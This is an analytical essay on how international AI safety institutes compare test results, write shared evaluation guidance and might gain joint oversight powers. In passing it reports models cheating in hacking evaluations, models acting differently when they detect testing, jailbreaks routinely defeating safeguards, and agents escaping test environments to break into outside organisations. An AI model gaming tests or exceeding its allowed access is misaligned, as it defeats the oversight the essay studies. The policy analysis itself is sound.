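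The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks but only about 11% of the Cybench tasks, while Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents found ways around the missing tool. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened only one model's results. That model is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the list of key findings.

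Seah and colleagues tested only two models and a few variations, and their margins of error were wide, so they could easily have missed an effect of several points. Their result is therefore only limited reassurance for institutes with slightly different methods, and it may not conflict with the first exercise, where small differences had large effects. They also warned that a low token limit might hold back more capable models, and the British institute later found that it did. Its *Updates on AISI's work* includes reports from 2026 that higher limits on computing raise the measured abilities of recent agents and change how fast the best models appear to be improving. A setting that made no difference in 2025 may therefore cause two institutes' results to differ a year later, so any agreed method will need frequent revision.

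Repeated attempts gave a steadier score, though most of the benefit came from the first five. A single attempt could have succeeded or failed on about half of the 79 Intercode tasks. Model E solved 39 of them on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 45.

The testers also found faults in the tasks. One prompt referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. A better agent could have worked around many of these problems, but the scores probably understate what the models could do. Institutes that share a benchmark also share its faults, which don't cause their results to disagree and can be found only by reading the transcripts.

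### British and American tests of single models

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. That year they jointly tested two models before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their report on the first, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the tests as "separate but complementary". The institutes discussed methods and findings, but each largely used its own tasks.

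As a result, the two institutes sometimes ranked the models differently. On the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, the new Claude solved 32.5% and the best older model 35%, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", Claude solved 36% and the best older model 29%. A month later, o1 beat its best rival by 45% to 35% on the American challenges. On the British ones, it tied at apprentice level, with 46%, and solved fewer of the easier tasks, 79% against 90%. Chance could explain much of this, because the sets were small, and both institutes warned against relying on such comparisons. Still, ministers who read different institutes' results could have disagreed about which model was ahead.

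The two institutes got similar results when they tried to break Claude's safeguards. The American testers used public jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British testers also used private methods and could get past them routinely. Agreement between different methods may be more useful to a government than two identical scores, since a flaw in one set of attacks would probably not affect the other. The institutes added that countries, including their own, differ on what counts as a harmful request.

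The American institute published its biology findings on Claude, but the British institute withheld its own, so outsiders cannot check whether the two agreed on one of the most serious dangers. In the American tests, Claude did better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had the right software tools, but it was well below them on most other topics.

The partnership continued after both institutes changed their names. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published a single set of results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24%. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of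 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall ability had a wider margin of error than those for other models because it came from a single benchmark.

The joint assessment gives governments one answer instead of two, but it does not show whether the two institutes would have reached that answer separately. Some problems could also affect both institutes at once. In the same month, the British institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

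### What the members agreed in February 2026

In December 2025 the members met AI companies and researchers in San Diego to discuss what they had learned about testing. They published the outcome on 12 February 2026 as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed on eight points:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Describe the method well enough for others to repeat it.
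- Choose settings that suit the purpose, whether that is to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

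Much of this follows from the joint exercises. The eight points mostly cover how to plan and report a test, and don't specify which tasks, prompts or limits to use. In the first exercise, the British and American teams could have followed all eight and still reported 73 and 83 on the same reading test. Readers would have known why the scores differed, but a government would still have had to decide which one to use.

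The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how an ability would lead to real harm, or what to test first when money and staff are short. They were unsure how much to publish about dangerous abilities, and how flexible a standard report form should be. They also had no agreed way to test a complete AI system, rather than the model inside it. The publication question directly affects comparability, because institutes have the strongest reasons to keep their methods secret when they test the most dangerous abilities.

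The American account was more cautious. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and limited it to automated evaluations. It added that the US center would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. Members can agree to use a common method and still compete to have their own chosen. In July 2026, the members completed more detailed best-practice guidance meant to make evaluations easier to compare.

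### Results that nobody had to act on

The exercises partly support the first premise. When institutes share code, tasks and logs, they can trace why their results disagree and remove many of the causes. They have not shown that they would get matching results if they separately tested a new and dangerous ability using methods they must keep partly secret.

The exercises have shown even less about what a government would do with such a result. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said that the second exercise did not indicate whether any system was unfit for release, and the British and American institutes attached similar warnings to their tests of Claude and o1. The models in the first two exercises were already public, and the testers concealed the models' names in the other results. No company stood to lose a product, and no member had to restrict a domestic company because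 of a foreign test.

Kimi K3 came closest to a real case. The testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and in one of ten attempts it took over the whole simulated network. They published this on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. Once the weights were out, nobody could have recalled the model. The testers recommended no action and had little reason to, since stronger models were already on sale and neither institute had authority over a company in China. A better test of the two governments would be a model from one of their own companies that both institutes considered too dangerous to release.

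## From shared test methods to common standards

The second premise of the argument for gradual growth is that comparable results support common standards. A common standard is a single written method or requirement that several countries accept. The network's July 2026 guidance is the closest its members have come to writing one.

### From a method to a law

Suppose an institute tries many prompts on 200 questions, keeps the prompts that work best, and reports the model's score on the same questions. The score will probably be too high, because the testers chose prompts that happened to suit those questions. A more careful institute sets some questions aside and uses them only for the final score. This is a test method, and a single team can adopt or drop it on its own.

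If several institutes find the method useful, they can recommend it in a best practice guide. They only have to agree among themselves, and nobody else has to follow their advice.

A formal international standard needs the approval of a recognised standards body. For AI, the main one is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Someone would have to propose a standard on evaluations, and the national delegations, which have equal votes, would have to reach a consensus on the text. Companies could still ignore it. But Fort (2024) pointed out in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that voluntary standards can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The institute's method would then be a legal requirement. A developer that reported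 its score on the wrong questions would break the law, and an authority could penalise it.

Governments can also skip a stage. A law can refer to a guide that no standards body has approved, and a ministry can write a test method into a contract.

### Fort's three models

Kristina Fort, who co-wrote the study of the first wave of institutes, argued for involving the institutes in standards while the network was still only a plan. In her view, they are suited to the work because they have their own technical experts, carry the credibility of a government body and already cooperate internationally. They also have "convening power", meaning they can gather the views of companies and researchers at home while representing the public interest.

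SC 42 is weaker on expertise. Most of its members are general standards organisations that know little about advanced AI and rely on domestic companies and other interested parties for information. Fort worried that industry could capture the process, and thought institutes could prevent this by becoming the members' main advisers on AI.

She compared three ways of organising the work:

| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
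|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul statement, through the network | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work inside |

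In the first model, a small group of like-minded governments could write standards quickly, revise them often, and later submit them to SC 42. China and others might reject rules they had no part in making, though Fort hoped many countries would copy them. Most institutes, especially the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff. In the third model, the institutes would have less control, because each country has one seat at ISO, usually held by its national standards body. But more countries would be involved, since SC 42 then had 39 full participants, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia.

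Later events most resemble the first model. The network's ten members wrote a common text among themselves and finished it about seven months after their meeting in San Diego, as quickly as Fort expected of a small group. But the text is a guide rather than a standard, and it lacks the safety thresholds that Fort gave as an example of what such a group could agree on.

### The guidance of July 2026

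*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a 20-page guide to automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades a model's answers. The network's members wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models for governments and businesses. Even Australia's new institute contributed, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

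The members advise evaluators to decide first why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, then look for an existing benchmark that measures it. Evaluators should avoid benchmarks on which all the best models score highly, and consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training. They should run a small test before the full one, and afterwards keep complete records of the model's answers and the settings.

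Some of the advice would have removed disagreements in the network's own joint exercises. The members say evaluators should always score answers in the same way, and in the first exercise the Singaporean and American programs extracted the final answer differently. But the members recommend fixed prompts for some purposes and prompts adapted to each model for others, so gaps like the one on the reading test could persist. They also recommend checking automatic graders against human judgements, but don't specify how much disagreement is too much.

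The members' most precise advice is to explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the set to improve prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 40 questions, this leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. If a model answers 40% correctly, the standard error on ten questions is √(0.40 × 0.60/10), or about 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for all 40. An evaluator with a small benchmark has to choose between an imprecise score and one biased by including the questions used for tuning. The members call the percentages a rule of thumb and add that a very large set needs a smaller share for tuning.

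They also warn that a score can mislead in several ways. A model may find the answers online, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A company that hosts the model may run a compressed version that performs worse than the original.

The guidance sets no legal requirements or risk thresholds. Nearly all the advice uses the word "should". The one thing the members say evaluators "must" do is ensure that a test of typical performance reflects how the model would perform in practice. They attach no penalty to this, and they offer no certificate for following the guidance. They also don't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who has followed every step still won't know from the guidance whether the model is safe enough to release.

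The guidance also leaves out many of the tests that matter most for dangerous models, including tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a harmful task. The members' second and third joint exercises were largely about safeguards and agents, so the members have more experience in these areas than the guidance covers. They refer readers to other publications on agents and plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

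### An American draft and its companions

The network based its guide mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US center. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center released the draft in January 2026 for voluntary use and invited comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The network's guide follows the first two parts closely and refers readers to the draft for detail. It still cites the January version, so the US center could change the basis of the common guide by revising its draft.

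The UK institute contributed the method of dividing up the questions, and some advice for business users comes from the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a guide by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. The members also recommend ready-made testing software, including Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Such software may standardize methods as much as any document does, because evaluators who use the same program also adopt many of the choices built into it.

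Critics of the American draft wanted a wider scope. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that accuracy was not enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective. Like the draft, the network's guide deals mostly with what models can do.

In February the members had left several questions open, and some members answered them in their own papers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists these papers. France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision their work would inform and which results would change the next step. It recommended starting with light tests and going deeper only if these find something.

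In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute says evaluators should publish as much as they safely can, including their methods, the model version, the uncertainty of the results and any conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold data that could help someone make a weapon, detailed ways around a model's safeguards, and some test questions, so that developers cannot train later models on them. Evaluators could send sensitive findings privately to developers or to members of the network. This would give the network a modest role as a trusted recipient and might help members compare results they cannot publish. The institute also warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage developers to game the tests.

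The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with complete products, such as a customer-service chatbot with access to company records. Testers of such a chatbot worry about invented refund policies rather than the invented historical facts that may concern testers of a general model. The institute recommends tests that resemble the product's real use, but concedes that the results are hard to compare across products.

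NIST has also moved towards custom tests. In August 2026 it invited comments on NIST AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A hospital may learn more from a test designed for its own chatbot than from a standard one, but the result would be less useful to a foreign government.

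### The slow route through standards bodies

Formal standards would have more authority than a guide, but they may arrive too late. According to Fort, ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start sooner. AI testing changes faster than that. A setting that made almost no difference in the July 2025 exercise mattered for newer models within a year.

NIST has been trying to speed up the process since 2025 by writing "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals for standards bodies to work from. For each topic, it publishes a concept paper, collects comments, writes and revises a draft, and then submits the text to a standards body. In July 2026 it released a full public draft on how to document models and data, while the draft on testing was still an outline. Even this faster route takes well over a year before formal negotiations begin, and a standards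 body will probably change both drafts.

The zero drafts resemble Fort's third model, except that they come from the US center's parent agency rather than from the institutes jointly. NIST says the testing draft will provide a general framework and won't focus on specific methods. This should help it last, but two institutes could both comply with such a standard and still get different scores.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants evaluation science, best practice and tools to develop alongside longer-term standards. This is a reasonable response to the slow pace of standard-setting. Evaluators can use a best-practice guide immediately and revise it when models change, although this doesn't help when companies choose to ignore the guide.

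### How voluntary methods become binding

Governments, customers and insurers can put pressure on such companies. A ministry that buys an AI system can require the seller to have it tested according to the network's guidance, and sue for breach of contract if the seller does not. An insurer can charge more to cover a product that has not been tested this way, or refuse to cover it. None of this requires a treaty or the approval of a standards body.

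There is some evidence that contracts can spread testing methods. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats over three years, after the US center had given it a similar contract. If it supplies both with similar tests, two members of the network will share methods without having negotiated a standard, although the two contracts may have different requirements. The evidence on insurers is weaker. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asserts that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting, but this concerns evaluations in general, not the network's methods.

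European law provides a much stronger example. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. Independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to do this, which the Commission published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories, but Meta is not. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

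The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mentions the network by its old name. When companies list the risks their model might pose, they have to consider relevant information from the AI Office, a scientific panel, and other initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. The network thus has a place in a regulatory text as a possible source of information about risks, but the passage doesn't oblige anyone to use its test methods.

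The code's drafters had considered a larger role for the institutes. In the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, they proposed to take into account "standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes". But the network finished its guidance a year after the final code, too late for the drafters to borrow from it as Allen and Adamson had hoped.

In this case the network borrowed from the code. In its guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the result). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed all three for European evaluations when, by their account, there were no quality standards for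 such tests. The order of events suggests that researchers' ideas can reach a regulatory text within a year, though it doesn't prove that the drafters took them from this paper.

The network's guidance could still acquire legal weight through the code, without any amendment to the law. Signatories must use at least "state-of-the-art" methods to draw out a model's abilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that they must also engage qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The network wrote its guidance for such evaluators. If the AI Office came to regard that guidance as the state of the art, a company that tuned its prompts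 on the final test questions might fall short of the code.

This would make a shared method binding in Europe and perhaps influential elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. *From Code to Compliance*, published by the European think tank interface, was more guarded, saying that the code's success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. In either case, the European Union would hold the legal authority, and the network would have supplied only the method.

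### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose two governments agree that a model gives correct advice on 30% of the difficult steps in making a dangerous virus. One might want to keep the model off the market, while the other might think it too useful for medical research to withhold. With more testing, they could learn how much the advice would help an attacker, but they would still have to decide how much danger to accept in return for the benefits.

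Fort expected like-minded countries to find common thresholds more easily, but the institutes leave the decision to others in their publications. The Singaporeans discuss pass marks "in the absence of a universal standard" and offer evaluators two ways to set their own. Evaluators can name certain failures as unacceptable and have the developer fix the product until they no longer occur, or they can compare the product with an earlier version, a similar product or a human doing the same job. Both methods are sensible for a customer-service chatbot, but comparing a frontier model with its predecessor could allow the danger to grow a little with each release.

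The EU code lets companies make the first decision about whether a systemic risk is acceptable. Each signatory has to describe and justify its own criteria and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Two companies could therefore get identical scores on identical tests but set different limits, and the AI Office would have to judge whether both had justified them. The right amount of testing is also open to dispute. *New paper in Science* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents work co-written by the AI Office on how evaluations can be informative without overburdening companies, and acknowledges that deciding how much is enough "is not straightforward".

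The premise has better support for shared test methods than for common limits on risk. The lack of common limits is only weak evidence that governments could never agree on them, because most institutes have no authority to decide how much risk their countries should accept.

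## From common standards to joint oversight

The last two premises of the argument for gradual growth are that common standards make joint oversight workable and that states will then grant the authority for it. Joint oversight would require states to collectively have the power to obtain a model, share confidential findings, rely on each other's test results, and order a developer to change the model or pause work on it.

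Common standards mainly help states rely on each other's test results, since a government is unlikely to accept a foreign score if it distrusts the method. Even with good methods, access to models and the authority to give developers orders still require a law or the company's consent.

### What the members can do at home

The European Union has by far the strongest powers in the network. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. According to the European Commission, the Office can request information and access to a model for evaluation, and can require a developer to reduce risks. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's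 *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and a developer discuss how the company assesses and reduces risks. It held such talks for a year before its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, described this period as very cooperative. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers whose models may pose systemic risks.

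Two incidents that summer tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which drew on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

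The Office's powers before a model's release are less clear. Constantin wrote that lawyers had told the press the AI Act exempts research, which puts a company's own testing out of the Office's reach. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found similar doubts among legal experts after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. If the lawyers are right, the network's strongest member may be unable to act while a dangerous model is still in the laboratory, when an order would do the most good.

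The Office is also short of people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also get scientific advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

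The AI Office is a form of joint oversight, because it acts for 27 states. Its authority comes from the AI Act and did not grow out of shared testing. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, five months before the network's launch and two years before the members finished their guidance on evaluations. The 27 states already had a common parliament and court, and a single market from which they could exclude products. The EU shows that states can share authority over AI companies, but its members created that authority first and are still working out the methods. The eight network members outside the EU share no such institutions with the EU or with each other.

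South Korea has the next strongest law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on the developers of very large models. The science ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. These powers belong to the ministry, not the Korean institute. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no penalties. The government can look into harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it relies on them to cooperate.

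Britain has no equivalent law. The Labour party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark did not commit to any, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, included no AI bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had proposed a standalone AI regulator in a private member's bill in 2023, but such bills rarely become law, as IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* notes. The US center, like the British institute, tests models by voluntary agreement.

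Britain's record counts somewhat against the fourth premise. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, its institute took part in three joint exercises, tested several models with the Americans and helped to write common guidance. If cooperation on testing creates pressure for legal authority, that pressure should have been stronger in Britain than in most countries. Yet the binding rules the government had promised became less likely. However, two years is a short time, and the guidance was only a few months old by late 2026.

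### What the institutes should tell each other

A joint overseer needs some information that companies and governments want to keep secret. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) examines what the British and American institutes should pass on to the network. Thurnherr chose these two because their countries have frontier companies, so they know things that most other members cannot find out themselves.

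Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposes that an institute first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, add to other institutes' abilities, or help the members agree. If so, the institute should check whether the information might belong to a company and whether a leak might help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. It should share the information unless one of these dangers applies. If one clearly does, it should keep the information from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. It should decide uncertain cases individually.

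| Category | Examples | Default |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons from running an institute | Share with the network |
| "Gray area" | Detailed evaluation methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, test results after a model's release | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Access to unreleased models, test results before release, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Withhold, or share with chosen allies |

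Her main reason for caution is that the institutes depend on the companies. If an institute passes on a company's trade secret, the company may stop sharing anything the law does not require it to disclose. The other worry is leaks, which become more likely with each new recipient. A criminal could use a tester's method for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. Test results could even show a rival state which line of research is worth pursuing.

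Thurnherr also mentions some less obvious risks. Institutes that share everything may stop checking each other's work and all come to rely on the same flawed method. An institute that has persuaded others to follow its research plan may find it harder to change course. But she thinks sharing could also discourage companies from moving to the country with the weakest safety standards and give countries without frontier companies more reason to trust those that have them.

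Almost everything the network has shared so far, such as Britain's Inspect software and the guidance on evaluations, belongs in the first category. Joint oversight before a model's release requires the third, because states cannot decide together whether to hold back a model if most of them have neither tested it nor seen the results. If the two institutes followed Thurnherr's advice, the whole network would work on methods, but the most sensitive tests would be limited to close allies, as Britain and the United States arranged for Claude and o1.

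She expects these categories to change. If the two institutes could compel companies to provide information, they would depend less on the companies' goodwill and could share more. Legal powers at home would then have to come before fuller cooperation abroad, whereas in the argument for gradual growth, cooperation leads to legal powers. Even with compulsion, ten governments would find it harder than two to prevent leaks.

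### Accepting a foreign result

Mutual recognition would partly avoid this problem, because only one government would need the model and the others could rely on its conclusion. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends that Britain not repeat public-safety tests already carried out in another country that signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. It notes that American and British regulators have such arrangements for medical devices.

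For the most sensitive tests, an institute may get the deep model access or security clearances it needs only if the developer is in its own country. Scholefield, Martin and Barten, whose treaty proposal depends on the institutes, take this point from earlier work by Ziosi and colleagues. They conclude that institutes would probably have to recognise each other's results under any international agreement.

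The third premise is somewhat persuasive here. The Tony Blair Institute considers common safety standards essential to mutual recognition, and a government would probably struggle to defend relying on a foreign test without knowing what the test involved. The network's guidance helps provide that knowledge.

But the institutes currently make few decisions that other members could recognise. Countries can accept each other's car safety certificates because a car either meets a safety rule or does not. The institutes publish scores, comparisons and warnings. The British institute has refused from the start to certify any model as safe, and its American partner could not keep an uncertified model off the market. To make decisions that others could recognise, the members would need a limit on acceptable risk, which they have not agreed on, and most of their countries would also need a new law.

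### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would give the institutes this authority. Companies could continue developing very large models only as long as the institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable.

The treaty would apply above a threshold of computing power used in training, measured in FLOP. The paper does not propose a figure. The proposals it reviews set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and the EU uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk. The institutes would set the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. They could add other measures, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

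The threshold needs revising because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁴ within three years to cover equally capable models. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months. A treaty that fixed the number in its text would soon be out of date, so it makes sense to leave the decision to a technical body. Setting the threshold would also give the institutes considerable power, since lowering it brings more companies under the treaty.

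Scholefield and colleagues would require three kinds of audit for models above the threshold. In the first, institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the model at intervals during development, with access to at least some of its inner workings, and could demand a safety case from the developer. Accredited private firms could carry out the other two, which would cover the developer's security and risk management.

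States would also need to know who was training large models. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much computing power each customer used. Governments could track shipments of AI chips through customs data, look for data centres in satellite images, and inspect sites. An international body might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as parties. China is not a member of the network, so the network could not fill this role as it stands.

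In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give the network "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable", but the detailed provisions are weaker. The institutes would determine that a model was too dangerous, and the states would then have to ensure that development paused. The network would set a binding threshold, gain access to models and make findings with legal consequences, but would depend on governments to enforce a pause. It would be very close to a regulator and far from the present network, whose members do not even have to share their results.

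Scholefield and colleagues do not expect shared testing alone to persuade states to sign a treaty. Governments and the public may first have to see AI as more dangerous, and people often react only after something has gone wrong. They therefore recommend that companies report harmful incidents. In this explanation, the pressure that might lead states to grant authority would come from accidents instead of comparable test scores. The incidents of summer 2026 partly fit this explanation. They led the AI Office to make formal demands, which it already had the power to do, but no state joined a treaty as a result.

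### When two institutes disagree

Suppose a company in country B is about to release a model. Country B's institute tests it and concludes that it would give a novice little help with making a dangerous virus. Country A's institute tests the same model with better prompts and finds that it would help a great deal. Both teams are competent, but they must keep their questions secret, so they cannot trace the cause of the difference the way the American and Singaporean teams did in the network's first exercise.

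Under present law, A could reach this point only if the company had chosen to give it the model, or if B's institute had shared its access, which Thurnherr advises against by default. If A is the British institute and the company is American, the testers can warn the company, the US center and their own ministers. The ministers have no law on frontier models that would let them block the release, even within Britain. The institute could publish a warning, but the company might then withhold its next model. Even if the testers persuaded the US center, it could not stop the release either, so the decision would remain with the company.

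If A is the EU's AI Office, it can require the company to reduce the risk and, in an extreme case, to take the model off the European market. The model would stay on sale elsewhere, and if the company published the weights, Europeans could still download a copy from abroad. If the developer is European, like the French company Mistral, a warning from the British institute could lead to an investigation by the AI Office, which can impose consequences at home. A foreign institute's finding therefore matters most when the developer's own government already has legal powers.

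Mutual recognition would make the disagreement less likely to come to light. If A's government had agreed to accept B's result, A would probably not have tested the model. If A had tested it anyway, both governments would be obliged to accept contradictory results, so the agreement would have to state whose test counts. The developer's home country is the natural choice, because its institute has the best access. A's finding would then have no legal effect unless the agreement let a country refuse recognition in cases of serious danger. Such a clause would protect A's public, but every use of it would weaken the promise that companies need to pass only one test.

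Under the treaty, a finding by country A's institute could lead to a pause in country B, but the provisions that Scholefield and colleagues list include no rule for disagreements between institutes, and their wording can be read either way. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, so doubts at A's institute might be enough to stop it. But states have to ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, and if B's institute disagrees, that condition may not be met.

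The choice of rule would matter a great deal. To illustrate the trade-off with invented rates, suppose each institute misses a real danger 20% of the time, wrongly finds one in a harmless model 10% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Who can order a pause | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of pausing a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One institute, acting for all | 20% | 10% |
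| Either of two institutes | 4% | 19% |
| Two institutes, only if both agree | 36% | 1% |
| Any six of ten institutes | 3% | Under 0.1% |

Mutual recognition corresponds to the first row, since a single institute tests for everyone. If either of two institutes can order a pause, a dangerous model gets through only if both miss the danger (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), but a false alarm from either one stops a harmless model (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). This rule would also let a government use its institute to hold back a foreign competitor. If both institutes have to agree to a pause, a government could protect its own company by pressuring its institute to refuse.

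In theory, a majority of ten institutes does well on both counts. But all ten would need deep access to an unreleased model, and Thurnherr's concern about leaks would apply to each of them, so the members would have to choose between better collective judgement and better secrecy. Their mistakes would also be correlated, because they increasingly use the same software and guidance. If all ten used the same flawed benchmark, their ten opinions would be worth little more than one. Common standards would make the institutes' results easier to compare, but would also make the institutes more likely to miss the same danger.

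Whatever the rule, B's government would have to carry out the pause. Inspectors and chip records might reveal that it hadn't, but Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the states. If B trusted its own institute and valued the company, the other states would need another way to put pressure on B. Some of the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed rely on trade restrictions for this, as Belfield's does.

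The amount of evidence required would also affect the outcome. Scholefield and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that many tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice in a real laboratory. Righetti would start from evidence that would convince a sceptical policymaker, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model get further towards a weapon. Such a trial might settle the dispute between A and B, but it would take much longer than a set of automated questions, and somebody would have to decide whether the company may release the model in the meantime.

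### Whether testers should also regulate

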